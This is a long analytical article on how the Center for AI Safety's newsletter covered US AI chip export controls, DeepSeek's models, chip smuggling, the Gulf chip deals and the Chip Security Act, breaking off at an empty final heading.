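# The AI Safety Newsletter on chip export controls and US–China competition in AI

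## The newsletter and the first chip controls, 2022 to 2024

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research and field-building nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, publishes the AI Safety Newsletter, a short digest of news about artificial intelligence and its risks. A recurring subject is the US effort to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, mainly through export controls, which are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. AI chips supply most of the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run AI models.

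The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the first issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* on 10 April 2023. New issues came out roughly every week for a while and now come out fortnightly. CAIS writes the newsletter for general readers (each issue says "No technical background required" at the top), and a typical issue has a few stories of several hundred words each, followed by a list of links. The newsletter also has an audio edition, whose episodes mostly run to ten or thirteen minutes according to the podcast directory Play Podcasts. Aidan O'Gara and Hendrycks were among the early authors, and Corin Katzke's name appears on later issues. The newsletter's archive for June to November 2026 lists Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks on every issue and Alice Blair on two.

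### Why a government can control AI chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and nearly all of them are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Nvidia, the leading designer, is American. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's designs, is Taiwanese. The machines that print the finest circuits come mostly from the Dutch firm ASML, the specialised design software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and much of the memory from South Korea. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer from early 2025, uses the term "chokepoint theory" for the idea that if a handful of firms in allied countries stop selling, the buyer has no other supplier and cannot easily build a replacement industry, because the tools for doing so are restricted too. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC surprised observers in 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip, but TSMC had been making chips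 of that generation since 2018, and Chinese production was small.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, acted on this advantage on 7 October 2022. It issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and warned that it would refuse most applications. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping to produce advanced chips in China. BIS gave military and human rights reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens.

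### How Nvidia's A800 escaped the 2022 rule

BIS required a licence for chips that met two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. For calculation speed, BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions (TOPS), by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the result had to be 4,800 or more. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second.

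Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip already in wide use, was over both lines, though only just. The A100 datasheet from Nvidia gives 624 TOPS for 8-bit whole numbers and 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit fractions. Either figure leads to the same score:

- 624 × 8 = 4,992
- 312 × 16 = 4,992

The datasheet also lists rates twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but BIS told exporters to ignore those. The A100's links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at one threshold, and the chip was 4 per cent above the other. BIS appears to have set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

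Nvidia needed to fall below only one of the rule's thresholds, and it chose to reduce link speed. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters that a Chinese distributor was advertising a chip called the A800 with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The company said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. This mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban on Chip Exports* described the other key specifications as the same or virtually the same. The A800 therefore still scored about 4,992 on processing, which was above the threshold, but it was legal to sell. Nvidia later modified its next flagship, the H100, in the same way and called the result the H800.

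The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both the processing limit and the link limit. The 2025 primer at one point describes it as covering chips over either limit, but a rule like that would have banned the A800.

Opinions differed on how much the slower links hurt Chinese buyers. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links can leave fast processors idle. An analyst Lee quoted thought the A800 was a clear downgrade for large data centres, but BIS came to a different view within a year.

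### What CAIS reported in August 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19*, dated 15 August 2023, opened with a story on the chip controls. It reported that Nvidia had responded to them with a chip that ran "just below the performance threshold", and that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of these chips. Nvidia's rival AMD was considering making a similar chip.

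This summary is serviceable for newcomers but misleading about the chip. The processor was over the legal limit and the speed of its links was cut by a third, whereas a reader would imagine a processor slightly slower than the limit. CAIS also wrote that the Biden administration had "partnered with international allies" in October 2022. Diplomacy with allied chipmaking countries did surround the policy, as the 2025 primer recounts, but BIS itself called the chip control "unilateral" and provided only for replacing it if other governments later adopted one.

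The rest of the story was mostly about American chip manufacturing. Congress had set aside $52 billion for the industry under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and more than 460 companies had applied for a share, but the money was proving hard to spend. TSMC had postponed the opening of its new plant in Phoenix, Arizona, because it lacked skilled workers. When it proposed to bring some over from Taiwan, the local union asked lawmakers to refuse them visas. The story also mentioned smuggling and raised the possibility of the government tracking who owns each chip.

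CAIS then reported that the previous week the administration had "banned" American investment in Chinese firms developing AI and other key technologies. Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, had spun off its Chinese business two months before the decision. The word "banned" was premature, because President Biden had signed an executive order telling officials to write regulations, and nothing was yet illegal under it. CAIS itself reported eleven months later that the Treasury had just issued draft rules.

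On whether keeping chips from China makes AI safer, issue #19 took no position. Its suggestion about tracking ownership was a way to make the controls work better, which assumes they are worth enforcing, but CAIS offered it as "one option" and moved on. (It did reword the story's opening after a reader complained about how it framed competition between the two countries.)

### The 2023 rule and issue #24

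On 17 October 2023 BIS rewrote the tests. It had learned, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that chips outside the old rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A data-centre chip now needs a full licence for China if it meets *either* of these conditions:

- its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more;
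- its total processing performance is 1,600 or more and its "performance density" is 5.92 or more.

Total processing performance is a tidier version of the old score. BIS defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add pairs, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. These pairs make up most AI computation, and the formula multiplies by 2 because each pair counts as two operations. The A100's total at 8 bits is 2 × 312 × 8, which is again 4,992. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the part of the chip that uses modern transistors.

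With the link test gone, the A800's slower links no longer counted for anything.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | about 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H800 | 4,800 or more | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |

The entry for the H800 relies on Nvidia's own account. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported a filing in which Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among its data-centre products at 4,800 or above. Nvidia also disclosed in the filing that the government had brought the rule forward for these chips from mid-November to 23 October.

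The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* covered the change in two short paragraphs on 18 October, a day after the announcement. This time CAIS correctly described the old rule as a limit on both processing and communication speed. It said the new rules "eliminate that second criteria", so powerful chips would face restrictions regardless of their communication speed.

That is right, although one passage in the rule appears to contradict it. In reply to a public comment about the transfer-rate test, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the revised entry contains no such test. The BIS press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), also lists "interconnect bandwidth" as removed, so the reply looks like a drafting error.

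In issue #24, CAIS left out the density test, which was meant to stop Nvidia from getting round the limit again by trimming its next chip's processing score to 4,700. It was also meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of small chips. Density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An imaginary data-centre chip with a score of 1,700, about a third of the A100's, would have a density of 8.5 if its area were 200 square millimetres, and would need a full licence. If an older manufacturing process spread the same performance over 400 square millimetres, the density would be 4.25, and the exporter would have to notify BIS, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a licence. At 600 square millimetres, the density would be about 2.8 and the chip could be sold freely. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown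 University, BIS used density as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, which let it control weaker but modern chips without also controlling obsolete ones.

Officials seem to have blurred the distinction between the two tests. They told reporters that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. It may well do so, but both chips were already caught on processing performance alone. The density test matters mainly for chips that score below 4,800 on processing performance.

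Issue #24's two-paragraph digest also omitted the rule's wider geographic reach, which is forgivable at that length. By CSET's count, BIS extended the chip controls to 43 more countries. It also began requiring licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that a Chinese firm could not simply buy through a foreign subsidiary.

The $5 billion figure is a clearer mistake. In August CAIS wrote that Chinese firms had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's modified chips, but in October it wrote that Nvidia had sold that amount. Two weeks later Fortune (2023) covered a Wall Street Journal report that the new rules might cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders. Nvidia had filled its orders for 2023 and was hurrying to deliver some of those for 2024. If these were the same orders, Nvidia had not yet received much of the money when issue #24 came out.

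CAIS again stopped short of calling the controls good or bad for safety. Its one loaded word was "loophole", which implies, as the government held, that the A800 defeated the purpose of the rule. BIS used the same word in its press release. CAIS also didn't give BIS's reasons for the controls, though by 2023 some of these came close to its own concerns. BIS now wrote that large AI models could help design weapons of mass destruction. One member of the public had written in to support the controls because unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world, and BIS replied, "BIS agrees." CAIS could have used these reasons to argue for the controls, or disputed them, but the same story in issue #24 went on to an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urging the US and Chinese governments to cooperate on AI.

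### China's chip industry in mid-2024

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #38*, of 9 July 2024, reported mixed signs about the state of China's own chipmakers. Shanghai Wusheng Semiconductor, a $2.5 billion company, had gone bankrupt. About 10,900 semiconductor-related firms had closed in 2023, nearly twice as many as in 2022, and 23 such firms had withdrawn plans to list on the stock market since the start of 2023. But in May 2024 the Chinese government had launched the third phase of its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with $47.5 billion.

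These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a count of closures means little without a count of new firms, and a subsidised boom will produce many of both. CAIS acknowledged this, noting that some observers saw the closures as a normal "failure phase" of Chinese industrial policy. Its evidence that the Big Fund was already helping was a rise of just over 3 per cent in a Chinese chip-share index, part of which had since reversed. The story did not mention the American controls on chipmaking equipment, which affect China's prospects of self-sufficiency more directly than a bankruptcy in Shanghai does.

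Third, the Treasury drafted rules that would ban American investment in Chinese AI systems built for certain uses or trained with more than a set amount of compute. The rules would also require investors to report other deals in AI and semiconductors. CAIS expected the final version by the end of the year.

The newsletter concluded that it was "unclear" whether the new restrictions and nervous investors would outweigh Chinese subsidies. That was a fair reading of the evidence in July 2024, but it addressed only industrial strength and left open whether a weaker Chinese chip industry would make anyone safer. CAIS made no recommendation on chips, though it did give policy advice in the same issue's lead story, about a Supreme Court decision that narrowed the powers of federal agencies. There it said lawmakers should pass laws specific to AI and give regulators broad discretion under them.

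## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the case for keeping the controls

CAIS had reported on chip controls in issues #19, #24 and #38 without saying whether they were worth having. It took a position in February 2025, after two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had persuaded many people that the controls were failing. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further, using reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

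DeepSeek released V3 after the newsletter's last issue of 2024. *AI Safety Newsletter #46*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published on 23 January 2025, covered R1 only briefly. In a list of links, it said that R1 rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It also reported that R1 had the highest score, 9.4 per cent, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 very hard academic questions that CAIS had just released with Scale AI. On 27 January, US technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its value in a day. CAIS made DeepSeek the lead story of issue #47, on 6 February.

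### The argument in issue #47

One explanation for the fall in Nvidia's shares was that investors now expected compute to matter less, since DeepSeek had built a leading model with a fraction of the compute American companies had. CAIS replied that this reasoning "doesn't hold up". Turning V3 into R1 had taken little compute, but only because V3 already existed and OpenAI had shown with o1 that the method worked. Reasoning models can also use much more compute, because developers can run more reinforcement learning, a model can spend longer on each answer, and companies will want to run many copies at once. CAIS saw no clear upper limit on how much compute would be worth paying for.

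CAIS argued that export controls "remain important" because compute still mattered. A compute advantage would help American companies develop frontier models and spread the economic benefits. But R1 showed that China would have very capable models, and any strategy for AI safety would have to allow for that.

Issue #47 moved too quickly from the importance of compute to the case for controls. Even if compute matters, controls will hurt Chinese developers only if they reduce the supply of chips, and the issue offered no evidence that they had. The benefit it named was also commercial. CAIS gave no argument that an American lead makes a catastrophe less likely, though readers of a safety newsletter might expect one.

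A bigger gap in the argument is that the figure that had alarmed investors, about $6 million, was the cost of training V3, so the low cost of turning V3 into R1 cannot explain it.

### What the $6 million covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours in each stage of training (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for one of Nvidia's weakened H800 chips.

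| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training are consistent with the rest of its report. Its 2,048 H800s would need to run continuously for about 54 days, and DeepSeek said pre-training took less than two months.

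DeepSeek stated plainly that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, added staff, data and infrastructure to the list of omissions. Gregory Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to the House science committee, said that the figure leaves out post-training as well, but the table includes it, at $10,000. It has no line, however, for an early R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used as teaching material for V3. (So work on R1 had begun before V3 was finished, and the order in issue #47 is tidier than the history.)

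Estimates of DeepSeek's company-wide spending are far higher. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis were confident that it had spent more than $500 million on GPUs, and believed it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. CSET put total spending closer to $1 billion.

Even after the corrections to the accounting, V3 was remarkably cheap to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, between the final training runs of V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama performed no better than V3 but took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many, on the better H100 chip. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text to a few small parts of the network. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion, also about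 11 times as many.

In September 2025 DeepSeek also disclosed the cost of training R1, which CTV News reported as $294,000, on 512 H800s, citing a paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this was in addition to the money spent on V3. It is only about 5 per cent of that sum, so CAIS was right that the last step was cheap. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, training took 80 hours, but 512 chips for 80 hours at $2 per chip per hour would cost only about $82,000. The rest presumably paid for other runs.

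### Whether V3 was cheaper than expected

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, supplied the explanation of V3 that CAIS had left out. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the best American models of a year earlier, by a margin equivalent to another twofold drop in cost. By those estimates, it would be normal for V3 to be eight times cheaper to train than those models. He put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper, which is no better than the trend.

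The conclusion depends heavily on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be only about 3.4 times, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. But the older estimate left out hardware and engineering efficiency, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives numbers that support the higher one. In their account, algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives about 4. V3 was probably close to the trend, although the American side of the comparison relies on one executive's rounded figure for one model.

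Cheaper training doesn't make chips less useful to developers who have many of them. Heim and Huang distinguished two effects of efficiency gains. The "access effect" lets a smaller developer reach a level of ability it could not afford before. The "performance effect" lets a developer with a huge cluster build something stronger with the same methods. They concluded that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. CAIS quoted this conclusion in issue #47 and credited it to RAND, which had published a version of the piece, *The Rise of DeepSeek*, under Heim's name alone.

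### Whether the controls backfired

Others thought that the controls had helped DeepSeek. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." American engineers had plenty of chips and felt little pressure to use them efficiently, it argued, while engineers in China had no choice. It predicted that China would one day make its own leading chips and would then have efficient methods as well. It also pointed to the black market in chips and the ease of using chips in other countries remotely.

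RAND answered this view a week later. Lin and Heim wrote that American companies also work on efficiency all the time, and that scarcity limits how many experiments engineers can run to make discoveries. If scarcity helped so much, small startups would lead the field. The controls had also hardly begun to take effect. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023 and which RAND considered a match for the H100. The H100 had 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, the chip that remained legal.

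The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* partly supports Brookings. DeepSeek worked hard to hide the delays from slow links like the H800's by having chips calculate while data was still moving between them. But any laboratory training a model of this design has to deal with such delays, and DeepSeek published its solution, so richer competitors can use it too.

RAND's point about timing is the strongest in the exchange. A model trained on chips nearly as good as the best can't show how a developer would fare without such chips, so it can't show whether the controls work. CSET reached much the same view in February 2025, citing Allen's judgement that assessing the controls would take time and new generations of chips.

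The defenders of the controls disagreed about how short of chips DeepSeek was. Heim and Huang called the compute gap DeepSeek's "primary constraint" and quoted its founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Amodei thought DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies, though he expected the gap to grow with the next generation of clusters. Heim and Huang also cited Liang as evidence of a fourfold compute disadvantage. But in the passage they quoted, he said that DeepSeek needed four times the compute to get the same result, which is a gap in technique, not chip supply.

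Amodei, Heim and Huang, and RAND all wanted the government to deal with the H20 chip. Reasoning models use a lot of compute when they answer questions, and the H20's fast memory suits it to that work. Issue #47's argument about the value of running reasoning models also supported dealing with the H20, but CAIS defended the controls in general and never mentioned the chip.

### Misuse of open-weight models

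A second story in issue #47 reported that Google had found hackers from more than 20 countries using its Gemini models, mostly for research, and that publicly known tricks for getting round Gemini's safeguards had failed. Google could also close the hackers' accounts, but people who run a downloaded model don't need an account. CAIS warned that open-weight models "will enable untraceable misuse".

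CAIS cited no test when it called R1 less resistant to misuse than Gemini, although tests existed. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, published the same week, mentioned security researchers whose attacks on R1's safeguards had succeeded every time. It also quoted Amodei, who said a DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" when Anthropic tested whether it would give information about bioweapons. He meant that nothing stopped the model from giving it.

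By December 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had tested DeepSeek-v3.2, a new open-weight model. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #67* reported that the model ranked sixth in text ability and scored poorly in every area of CAIS's risk index except one, a measure of harmful behaviour in text-based games. The same story also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the third-best safety score among frontier systems.

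Chip controls do little about this kind of risk. They may delay a Chinese model, but once it is public a hacker needs few chips to run it, and Heim and Huang accepted that controls have less effect on single users than on something like mass surveillance. Chip controls also do not stop Chinese users from downloading American open-weight models. Issue #44, in late 2024, had covered a Chinese military tool built on Meta's Llama. Amodei's essay did not discuss open weights at all, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out. CAIS at least told its readers to expect capable Chinese models, though it did not say what a safety strategy should then include. Heim and Huang proposed better defences against hostile uses and institutions to assess AI risks.

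### Chinese developers and their chips in 2025 and 2026

Many Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's best chips abroad, so evidence of how they would fare without them was slow to emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* summarised a Financial Times report that the two companies were leasing data centres in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators. Chinese chips were not an adequate substitute. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) projected that Nvidia's lead over Huawei would reach a factor of seventeen by 2027. According to Huawei's published plans, its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its best existing one.

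In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, prompting another round of alarm about American leadership. DW reported that K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests "with far less computing power", but Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on overall ability. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* also cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. That lag is small after almost four years of controls, though the institute's analysis did not yet include K3.

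But K3 is poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips. OODA Loop reported that, according to three people familiar with the matter, Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips, including some from the advanced Blackwell generation. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said the training took place in Thailand. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* reported that he also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. If he is right about the distillation, part of K3's ability came from compute that Anthropic paid for.

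Better evidence of a shortage came in November 2026, when the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, wrote that the restrictions could delay it until 2027.

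These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access. Z.AI's delay may also have several causes. OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder at the same time (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026), and a rule issued in November can hardly be the main reason that a model due that month was late. Still, a company that expects to take twice as long without foreign data centres evidently needs the compute, which was CAIS's central claim in issue #47. The same reports also show a weakness in the controls, which for four years let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not import. Brookings had pointed this out in January 2025.

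## The diffusion rule, chip smuggling and renewed sales to China, 2025 to 2026

When Brookings made that point, BIS had just issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which governed where American AI chips could go outside China. The Center for AI Safety explained it in issue #46, on 23 January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, and what a company could do depended on the tier of the country where it had its headquarters.

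| Headquarters | AI chips | Controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (US allies) | Free to deploy in tier 1, limited numbers in tier 2 | Could develop them in tier 1 and deploy them in tiers 1 and 2 |
| Tier 2 (most other countries) | Limited numbers in tiers 1 and 2 | Could not train or deploy them |
| Tier 3 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China) | None in any country | None in any country |

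Companies from tiers 1 and 2 could not deploy chips or controlled models in tier 3 either. The rule did not limit what companies did inside the United States.

The diffusion rule controlled models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate in a large training run, would need about 69 million hours to reach that limit. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, so the limit was about 25 times higher. A fixed limit also becomes looser as algorithms improve. Lin and Heim estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model sixteen months later with a quarter of the compute, and the rule would not apply.

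The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, a few days before it was due to take effect. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) led with the news on 20 May. The ban on selling advanced chips to China stayed in force. BIS promised a replacement rule and said it would meanwhile concentrate on keeping American chips out of Chinese AI development. Bloomberg expected new restrictions on countries that had passed chips on to China, such as Thailand and Malaysia.

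### The Gulf deals

In the same story, CAIS covered two agreements that President Trump had announced the week before. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) would get up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Of these, 100,000 would go to the Emirati firm G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Saudi Arabia's new state AI company, Humain, would receive 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a first phase.

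Each year, G42 alone would receive nearly 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and the chips would be much better.

CAIS gave two arguments for the deals. The deals would bring American AI companies investment that might otherwise have gone to China, and they would let those companies build data centres that the US electricity grid could not power. Some US officials, however, feared that the sales would erode the American lead in compute. CAIS concluded that the overall effect on US interests was "difficult to evaluate" because the terms were unclear.

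That was reasonable a week after the announcement, but CAIS could have told readers what the answer depended on. If the United States is short of electricity rather than chips, sending chips to Abu Dhabi does little harm to American developers, who could not have run them at home. If chips are the bottleneck, those exports leave fewer for American data centers. The answer also depends on who controls the chips, and under the announced terms American companies would run four-fifths of those in the UAE.

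### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had described smuggling as a small trade in issue #19, in August 2023. Vendors bought chips second-hand from American buyers, or from Nvidia through companies based outside China. They usually had only a few to sell and charged about twice the list price. CAIS suggested tracking chip ownership, including occasional checks that each chip's legal owner still had it.

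By issue #55 the trade had grown to "potentially 100,000 chips" in 2024. CAIS gave no range and did not explain the figure. The next month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a much fuller estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model extrapolates from known cases, and they warned that the result is not a count of confirmed ones.

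Grunewald and Fist drew partly on journalists' reports of single orders as large as 2,400 H100s for $120 million. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Listings for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average, and listings for single cards about 400. But several sellers may advertise the same chips, or chips they don't have, and Grunewald and Fist called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". The founder of a Chinese startup told them there were more than 100,000 H100s in China, but that is a guess about all the H100s there, including any that arrived before 2024.

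In the body of the paper, they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. CAIS's use of "potentially" fits the evidence better.

Prices are a useful check on estimates of smuggling because they don't depend on counting chips. According to reports collected by Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. According to CAIS, buyers had paid double in 2023. The fall in the premium while demand was rising suggests that the supply of smuggled chips grew a great deal.

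Even so, smuggling was probably a minor source of China's compute. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 per cent. The other sources they considered were Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H20, which was then legal to export. American prosecutors brought further smuggling cases in March 2026, but prosecutions cover only smugglers who are caught, so they can't show how much was smuggled in total.

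### The Chip Security Act and CAIS's own position

CAIS mentioned the 100,000 chips while describing the Chip Security Act, a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. Location verification is a technical check that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. CAIS wrote that the bill would strengthen the controls by "preventing AI chips from being smuggled into China". That is too strong, since a location check detects a missing chip but doesn't stop anyone from moving it. CAIS reported no objections to the bill, though it linked to an article on whether location verification could stop smuggling.

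The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's sister organisation for political advocacy, has endorsed the bill. In its statement, it wrote that "an estimated 140,000 advanced chips", worth $5–7 billion, reached China in 2024. This matches the CNAS median, but the Action Fund left out the range, which shows that the true figure could be less than a tenth of that.

In issue #55, CAIS did not mention the Action Fund or any position of its own on the bill. The Action Fund may not yet have endorsed it. The Action Fund's statement is undated, but it refers to Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi as a "former" ranking member, which suggests that it came later. In issue #67, in December 2025, CAIS noted in one line that Nvidia had announced location verification technology, again without mentioning the Action Fund. Since its account of the bill had been entirely favourable, CAIS should have disclosed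 the tie whenever it returned to the subject after the endorsement.

### How location verification works

One method relies on the time a chip takes to answer a message. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them travelling each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away:

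200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Slow equipment and winding cables only make a chip look farther away than it is. To make it look nearer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put a copy close to the server, or find a faster route for the signal. A radio link at the full speed of light would raise the limit from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose a buyer in Singapore has sent its chips to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal over fibre from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach the chips and return, and the server would detect the delay. Checking chips in Hanoi is harder because the city is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out the chips being in China.

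Grunewald and Fist recommended software of this kind, which would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. BIS could require this proof regularly as a condition of an export licence. They also proposed that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner, similar to the register CAIS suggested in 2023. The two measures work well together because a register records who should have a chip and a timed reply tests whether the chip could be at that owner's location.

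### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's tool from December 2025, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. That makes it hard to believe that the requirements are infeasible, but a tool for willing customers does not have to withstand tampering by smugglers. The Action Fund therefore also overstates the case when it describes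 location verification as "a proven technology".

If owners had to prove a chip's location regularly, a smuggler who kept a chip offline would miss a deadline, and BIS would know which chip to ask about and who had exported it. The requirement would help more with future sales than with chips already in China.

Another worry is that a tracking mechanism could let someone disable chips remotely. The Action Fund says the technology needs no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes", and timing a signed reply does not require the ability to switch a chip off.

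The bill may also demand less than its supporters suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quoted the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". About four kinds would qualify, including timed replies and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objected that audits have to be random or at very short notice to work, because a buyer who expects them can prepare. If the department settled for scheduled audits, the law would add little to what a determined smuggler already has to evade.

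### The H20 and H200 sales

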